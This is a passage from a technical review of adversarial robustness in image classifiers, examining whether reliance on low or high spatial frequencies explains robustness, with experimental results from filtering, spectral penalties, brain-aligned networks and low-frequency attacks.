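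Huang and colleagues attribute the lower clean accuracy of adversarially trained networks to their making little use of high frequencies. They note that the standard CIFAR-10 network has about the same accuracy as these networks (80.6%) when it is given only the lowest 20 by 20 frequencies. But that network had never trained on filtered images. Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' results for DenseNet-121 allow a fairer comparison. The network reached 93.0% after standard training, 89.7% after training on only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies, and 82.9% after adversarial training. Losing the upper frequencies explains about a third of the drop. The rest could come from low-variance directions inside the lower block, which the robust rule also suppresses, or from difficulties in training.

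#### Inside the first layer

A year earlier, in *What Do Adversarially trained Neural Networks Focus*, the same group (Huang, Tao and colleagues, 2022) trained a smaller network, a ResNet-20, on CIFAR-10 and measured the ratio of low- to high-frequency content in its first layer's output. The ratio rose from about 1 to 2.03 during standard training and to 6.36 during adversarial training. The first-layer filters also became smoother. However, "low frequency" here means only the average value of each output map, and everything else counts as high. The higher ratio therefore shows that the outputs became more uniform, but not which frequencies the network suppressed.

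They also blurred the test images. Keeping only the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies reduced the adversarially trained network's clean accuracy from 76.7% to 74.2% and raised its accuracy under a PGD attack from 43.1% to 46.1%. This may mean that its remaining high-frequency weight did more harm than good, but the filter may have helped for another reason. Removing just the outermost frequencies raised accuracy under a second attack from 39.8% to 61.1%, with almost no effect on clean images. Such a large gain suggests that the attacks were computed without the filter, in which case an attacker who knew about it would probably do better.

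They suggest that the neglect of fine detail has a cause outside the Gaussian account. Networks learn high frequencies late in training, and adversarial training changes the perturbed images at every step, so fine detail may never stay stable long enough for the network to learn it. They varied the batch size to test this, since smaller batches mean more frequent changes. Accuracy under attack stayed between 41.7% and 44.3% and was highest at a middle batch size, which gives the idea little support.

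### Diffusion features and stronger robust networks

A network's adversarial perturbations can be mostly low-frequency even without adversarial training. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* (February 2026) compares three CIFAR-10 classifiers: a standard one, an adversarially trained one, and a linear classifier on the internal features of a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise. PGD perturbations of the diffusion-based classifier had little high-frequency energy, much like those of the adversarially trained network. The diffusion-based classifier resisted small attacks better than the standard network, but it still needed adversarial training to compete under larger perturbations. On ImageNet, the standard network was less sensitive to high frequencies to begin with, so there is less of that sensitivity to remove.

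The diffusion result evidently depends on what the network learns to do with noisy images, as well as on the noise itself. The Gaussian model suggests a role for noise, because a classifier that works from noisy images should put less weight on low-variance directions. To compare tasks, the researchers trained the same kind of network to classify noisy images instead of cleaning them. They then used each set of features as a guide during adversarial training, by rewarding a new network for matching them. With 1 million synthetic training images, accuracy under attack was 63.4% without a guide, 64.1% with the diffusion features, and 62.6% with the features from noisy classification. The features from noisy classification also increased sensitivity to middle and high frequencies.

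The same paper also looks for low-variance directions among a network's final features. It measures accuracy using only the highest-variance principal components of those features, then adds more components. After plain adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the network needed 14 components to recover 99% of its clean accuracy, but its accuracy under attack was highest with 9. Adding the next five improved accuracy on clean images and reduced it under attack, which is the trade-off that the Gaussian account describes, here in feature space. With synthetic training images, both numbers were 11, so not all robust networks show this trade-off.

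Most of the frequency measurements in this section come from networks with about 50% accuracy under attack, and newer networks are much more robust. A vision transformer trained with 50 million synthetic images and guided by diffusion features reached 95.1% accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images and 72.0% under AutoAttack, a standard set of strong attacks, with an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. A large convolutional network trained with plain adversarial training and no synthetic images reached 84.6% and 55.3%.

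In the Gaussian model, more data could not close such a gap in clean accuracy, because the learner already knows the distribution and still has to give up the evidence in low-variance directions. The transformer's clean accuracy is only about a point below that of Yin and colleagues' standard network. Perhaps coarse structure contains nearly all the class information that fine detail does, and earlier robust networks had too few examples to learn it. Alternatively, the new networks may use high frequencies in ways that small perturbations cannot disrupt. Measuring the strongest networks' margins in each frequency band would help to distinguish these possibilities.

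## Does shifting a network toward low frequencies make it robust?

Adversarially trained networks are less sensitive to high frequencies than standard ones. This shift toward low frequencies could cause their robustness or only accompany it. To find out which, researchers have to produce the shift without ordinary adversarial training and then attack the network. If heavy weight on high frequencies is the main source of vulnerability, removing that weight should provide much of the robustness that adversarial training does.

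The Gaussian model suggests how much. Suppose that an image has five octaves, that power falls as 1/f², and that the most accurate rule puts equal weight on every wave, as the even perturbation spectra on CIFAR-10 suggest. Suppose also that this rule classifies 97.7% of images correctly. We can then compare the effect of cutting off octaves with that of Kumano's robust rule, here with τ at 16 times the smallest variance:

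| Rule | Clean accuracy | Distance from a class mean to the boundary (most accurate rule = 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Most accurate | 97.7% | 1 |
| Top octave removed | 96.3% | 1.6 |
| Top two octaves removed | 93.9% | 2.4 |
| Robust rule | 95.1% | 2.8 |

In this model, a crude cut brings most of the robust rule's gain.

### Filters and fog-like noise

In 2019, Yin and colleagues trained networks with a fixed low-pass filter at the input. On CIFAR-10, the filter kept the lowest 15 by 15 frequencies and reduced clean accuracy by four percentage points. Average accuracy on a standard set of image corruptions rose from 77.3% to 83.0%, compared with 81.0% for an adversarially trained network. Accuracy rose from 56.8% to 87.7% on glass blur, but fell from 90.0% to 81.9% on fog and from 82.3% to 69.2% on reduced contrast.

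The ImageNet results were less encouraging. The filter kept the lowest 45 by 45 frequencies, which removes about 96% of the energy of random pixel noise. Accuracy on noisy images rose only from 44.9% to 49.0%, while training on noisy images raised it to 69.6%. The filtered network was 70.8% accurate on clean images, so the remaining 4% of the noise energy lowered its accuracy by about 22 points. It was still very sensitive to noise at the frequencies the filter kept. Something similar happens in the Gaussian model, where the highest remaining frequencies become the new low-variance directions after a cut.

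These tests used corruptions, which are not designed to fool a particular network. Yin and colleagues expected deliberate attacks to succeed despite filtering, because a standard network is fragile at nearly every frequency. They said this was why defences based on JPEG compression, which discards fine detail, had failed.

The previous section described an attempt to improve robustness at low frequencies by training on fog-like noise. That training lowered accuracy on milder fog too, from 96.1% to 90.9% at the mildest level and from 90.7% to 71.8% at the second most severe.

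### A penalty on the gradient's spectrum

Krishnamachari and colleagues left the images alone and changed the training loss instead. They penalised the share of the input gradient's power that lay outside a chosen band. For the low-frequency version, the penalty is proportional to

Σ Pₖ, summed over all k > N/6,

where N is the image's width in pixels and Pₖ is the share of the power in the ring of waves with k cycles per picture. On CIFAR-10, a ResNet-50 gave these results:

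| Training | Clean images | Only frequencies up to 5 cycles | Single-wave noise of ℓ2 length 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 94.9% | 18.6% | 31.5% |
| Penalty favouring low frequencies | 87.1% | 78.3% | 47.5% |
| Penalty favouring middle frequencies | 90.6% | 46.2% | 54.3% |
| Penalty favouring an even spread | 87.9% | 45.0% | 48.7% |
| Adversarial training | 81.6% | 67.5% | – |

The network trained with the low-frequency penalty classified strongly blurred images better than the adversarially trained network did. The middle-frequency penalty worked best against noise made of a single wave, averaged over all frequencies.

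Krishnamachari and colleagues do not report the penalised networks' accuracy under adversarial attack, and the penalty does not guarantee that this accuracy improves. The penalty limits the share of the gradient at high frequencies, so a network can satisfy it by becoming more sensitive to low frequencies without becoming less sensitive to high ones. How easily an attacker succeeds depends on the size of the gradient as well as its spectrum.

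### Adversarial training in selected bands

Maiya and colleagues restricted the perturbations used in adversarial training to part of the frequency spectrum. If high frequencies are the main weakness, training against high-frequency perturbations should be enough to make a network robust.

They trained one network for each of four bands, and then 64 more for single DCT frequencies. Each network resisted attacks at the frequencies it had trained on. This held for low frequencies too, so networks can learn robustness there despite the failure with fog-like noise. Training at middle or high frequencies also protected against attacks at a fairly broad range of other frequencies, while training at low frequencies protected against fewer.

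In another experiment, they trained networks on perturbations across the whole spectrum, weighting the lower half by λ and the upper half by 1 − λ. On TinyImageNet and ImageNet, a larger λ made networks more robust and less accurate on clean images, although robustness on ImageNet fell sharply once λ reached 0.9. On CIFAR-10, robustness rose at first and then fell steeply as λ grew. High-frequency perturbations are therefore essential to adversarial training on CIFAR-10, while low and middle frequencies matter more on the other two datasets. This matches the frequencies to which standard networks are sensitive on each dataset.

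The CIFAR-10 result also helps explain Ortiz-Jiménez and colleagues' finding that margins grew most at high frequencies, where the training perturbations had almost no energy. If robustness collapses when the high-frequency part gets too little weight, that part probably matters a lot despite its low energy.

### Networks trained to imitate mouse and monkey vision

Some researchers make networks more robust by training them to imitate animal brains. Li, Ortega Caro and colleagues (2023), in *Robust deep learning object recognition models rely on low frequency information*, proposed that these networks are robust partly because they inherit a preference for low frequencies. They examined one network aligned with recordings from the visual cortex of mice and another trained to predict the responses of monkey neurons. For each, they searched for the smallest ℓ∞ perturbation that changed each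 prediction. They also computed the half-power frequency, below which half of the perturbation's energy lies, as a fraction of the sampling rate:

| Network (greyscale images) | Average smallest perturbation | Half-power frequency |
|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, standard | 1.34/255 | 0.442 |
| CIFAR-10, mouse-aligned | 3.09/255 | 0.316 |
| TinyImageNet, standard | 1.93/255 | 0.316 |
| TinyImageNet, monkey-aligned | 2.64/255 | 0.306 |

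The mouse-aligned network fits the proposal well, but the monkey-aligned network does not. Attackers needed perturbations 37% larger to fool the monkey-aligned network, even though its half-power frequency fell by less than the measurement uncertainty. Li and colleagues suggest that monkey vision also encodes robust features that are not low-frequency.

Li and colleagues then imposed a bias toward low frequencies directly, by placing a fixed Gaussian blur with a standard deviation of 1.5 pixels in front of a ResNet-18. In a second network, they replaced the blur with a projection onto the 512 principal components of highest variance. Both networks reached about 90% accuracy on CIFAR-10. Li and colleagues describe the two networks' robustness as on par with that of the other robust networks they examined. Those included networks trained only to withstand corruptions, so the comparison does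 not show that blurring matches adversarial training.

Blurring may leave a model's reliance on high frequencies unchanged. In a linear model, the most accurate weights for blurred images amplify each frequency by as much as the blur weakened it, so the blur and the weights together give the same rule as before. But the blur slows learning. This blur preserves half the amplitude of waves of 4 cycles per picture and about 6% at 8 cycles, so gradient descent needs roughly 260 times as many steps to learn a weight at 8 cycles as it would without the blur. A gain from blurring may therefore depend on when training stops. The projection is a cleaner test because it permanently discards the remaining components.

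### Correlation and intervention in brain-guided networks

Shao, Ren and colleagues (May 2026), in *Dissociating spatial frequency reliance from adversarial robustness advantages*, combined the two kinds of evidence. They started with networks trained both to classify photographs and to match human brain activity measured by functional MRI. Each network was matched to one of seven areas along the ventral visual stream, the chain of brain regions that supports object recognition. Matching later areas had made the networks more robust, but matching random signals or responses to the wrong pictures had not.

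Shao and colleagues attacked these networks and four controls with PGD at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255. They calculated what share of each network's perturbation power fell in each octave, and how that share changed relative to an unguided network. Across the ten other networks, these changes had the following rank correlations with the gain in robustness:

| Band (cycles per image) | Correlation with robustness |
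|---|---|
| Below 3.5 | 0.87 |
| 7 to 14 | −0.67 |
| 28 to 56 | 0.98 |
| 56 to 112 | −0.81 |

The 28–56 band is called the "human channel" because earlier experiments found that people rely on it to recognise objects. The four correlations are weaker evidence that frequency is the cause than they seem, because they are not independent. The shares add up to 100%, so a network whose share of power falls in the top octave must gain share elsewhere.

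Next, they trained new ResNet-18 networks from scratch on 50 ImageNet classes and imposed the biases directly. They used phase scrambling, which keeps the amplitude of each wave but randomises its phase, and so destroys edges and shapes in the affected band. In the weak version they scrambled 30% of the training images, and in the strong version 50%. They left the test images unaltered, trained five networks per condition, and attacked them with budgets from 1/255 to 7/255. The table compares average accuracy over these budgets with that of ordinary training:

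| Band left intact in the scrambled images | Robustness |
|---|---|
| Below 3.5 cycles | Similar or slightly higher |
| Low frequencies, with a gradual cut-off | Similar or slightly higher |
| 28 to 56 cycles | Clearly lower, and lower still with the strong bias |
| Below 3.5 cycles in some images, 28 to 56 in others | Lower |
| Everything except 28 to 56 cycles | Lower |
| Everything except below 3.5 cycles | Lower still |

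(The printed formula for the 28–56 condition would preserve about 16 to 32 cycles instead. Multiplying those limits by 1.75 gives exactly 28 and 56, so they may refer to smaller images. The measured perturbation spectra did shift towards the intended band.)

So the band with a correlation of 0.98 was harmful when favoured on its own. The gain from the low-frequency bias was small. Shao and colleagues call it modest in their results, but in their methods they write that all the biased networks were comparable to ordinary ones or less robust. When they filtered the images instead of scrambling them, robustness did not improve.

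They also compared the two low-frequency biases that had worked best with brain guidance under matched training, starting from pretrained networks as in the earlier work on brain guidance. One bias shifted the perturbation spectrum toward low frequencies about twice as far as brain guidance had, and the other up to four times as far. Yet the first network was no more robust than any of the seven brain-guided networks, and the second only matched the one guided by the lateral occipital area, a network that had barely shifted toward low frequencies.

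Shao and colleagues conclude that the shift towards low frequencies is mostly a by-product of learning brain-like representations. They suggest that robustness comes from how a network arranges categories in its internal space, but they did not test this in the study. They add that training on biased images may be the wrong method, since the brain's preferences could come from its wiring.

### Low-frequency attacks on robust networks

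*Low Frequency Adversarial Perturbation* (Guo, 2018) found that near-optimal perturbations exist in a low-frequency subspace with 1/64 of the original dimensions. If sensitivity to high frequencies were the whole problem, such perturbations should be harmless, especially to an adversarially trained network. For a linear classifier with equal weight on every wave, perturbations confined to a subspace that small would have to be eight times as long as unrestricted ones to have the same effect.

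In *On the Effectiveness of Low Frequency Perturbations*, Sharma, Ding and Brubaker (2019) tested an adversarially trained ImageNet network and four defences built on it, all winning entries in a 2017 competition. When perturbations were limited to the lowest 18% of frequencies, the defended networks were roughly as vulnerable as an undefended one. The four defences, which processed the image before classification, added almost no protection. Limiting perturbations to these frequencies did not make attacks on undefended networks more effective.

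Three details limit how far the result applies. The network had trained partly on perturbations made with other networks, which is a weaker form of adversarial training than PGD against the network itself. Maiya and colleagues used a stronger form on ImageNet and found improved robustness at all frequencies. The perturbation budget was large, at 16/255, and people could see the low-frequency perturbations.

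Third, the outcome was different on CIFAR-10. Against a PGD-trained network, an unrestricted attack with a budget of 8/255 succeeded on 54.6% of images. The success rate fell to 46.4% when the attack was limited to the lowest 16 by 16 frequencies, and to 26.5% when it was limited to the lowest 4 by 4. These rates seem to include the 12.9% of images that the network misclassifies without any attack. If so, the attack limited to the lowest 4 by 4, which are 1.6% of the frequencies, still caused about a third as many additional errors as the unrestricted attack.

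*Frame the adversary* (Kouni, Perrakis and colleagues, 2026) offers similar evidence, though it did not test low frequencies separately. It built perturbations from localised wave patterns that were not restricted to high or low frequencies. Perturbations made for one robust ImageNet network fooled others 63.4% of the time on average, compared with 30.9% for AutoAttack. The comparison is rough because the paper equalised the volumes of the two sets of allowed perturbations, which lets its perturbations be much longer than AutoAttack's in some directions.

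As the previous section showed, under the Gaussian account robust training should make a network easier to fool along high-variance directions. But in the worked example, the boundary along the high-variance direction stayed far beyond the attacker's budget, so the account less easily explains why small low-frequency perturbations succeed.

### Variance relative to class signal

A defender of the Gaussian account can reply that the account concerns variance relative to class signal. Frequency is only a proxy for this, so filtering by frequency tests a rough version of the account.

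The reply explains several of the results above. Under 1/f² power, waves of 28 to 56 cycles have between 1/800 and 1/3,100 of the variance of the slowest wave, so the "human channel" is a low-variance band. A network pushed towards it loses the evidence in high-variance directions and has to rely on the low-variance ones. In the worked example, a rule that used only the low-variance direction had 0.1% accuracy under attack, compared with 1.3% for a rule that used both directions. The account therefore predicts both the harm that Shao and colleagues found and the harm from scrambling the lowest frequencies.

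It also suggests that their low-frequency bias brings only modest gains in robustness. Scrambling keeps amplitudes, so it removes class signal from a band but leaves the variance nearly unchanged. If half of the training images are scrambled, the average class gap in that band falls by half, and the weight a linear rule gives the band falls by roughly half too. In the five-octave model, halving the weight on the top two octaves increases the distance to the boundary by a factor of about 1.5, compared with 2.4 when that weight is removed entirely. A deep network may lose even less of this weight, because it can learn to recognise scrambled images and treat them separately.

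The same objection applies to the "low-frequency" perturbations of Sharma and colleagues. Their block of frequencies on ImageNet extends to about 64 cycles along each axis, where a wave has about 1/4,000 of the variance of the lowest-frequency wave, so an attack confined to that block can still exploit low-variance directions. The objection does not apply to the 4 by 4 block on CIFAR-10, which contains only waves of up to 1.5 cycles along each axis. Some vulnerability evidently remains along directions in which images vary a lot.

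The reply also doesn't explain why the brain-guided networks gained more robustness with a small shift than the biased networks did with a large one. Li and colleagues' monkey-aligned network gained robustness with hardly any shift. If a network's sensitivity, relative to the score that separates its classes, falls by the same proportion at every frequency, attackers need larger perturbations but the perturbation spectrum stays the same. Removing unconstrained weight from every frequency band could have this effect. The most accurate Gaussian rule has no such weight.

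Li and colleagues' projection onto principal components selects directions by variance, as the reply requires. But the principal components of photographs are approximately waves, so on CIFAR-10 the projection is nearly the same as a sharp low-pass filter. It also ignores how much class signal each direction carries. A better test would remove only the directions along which an attacker can close the gap between classes, whatever their frequency. Nobody has yet measured those gaps for each wave.

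In the closest existing experiment, Ilyas and colleagues used standard training on images in which only a robust network's features still predicted the label, and the resulting network was fairly robust. Removing class signal can therefore improve robustness where shifting a network's frequency preference does little. This supports the reply's claim about class signal, but it doesn't establish its claim about variance, because the features that stopped predicting the label could be any functions of the image, including ones that vary a great deal.
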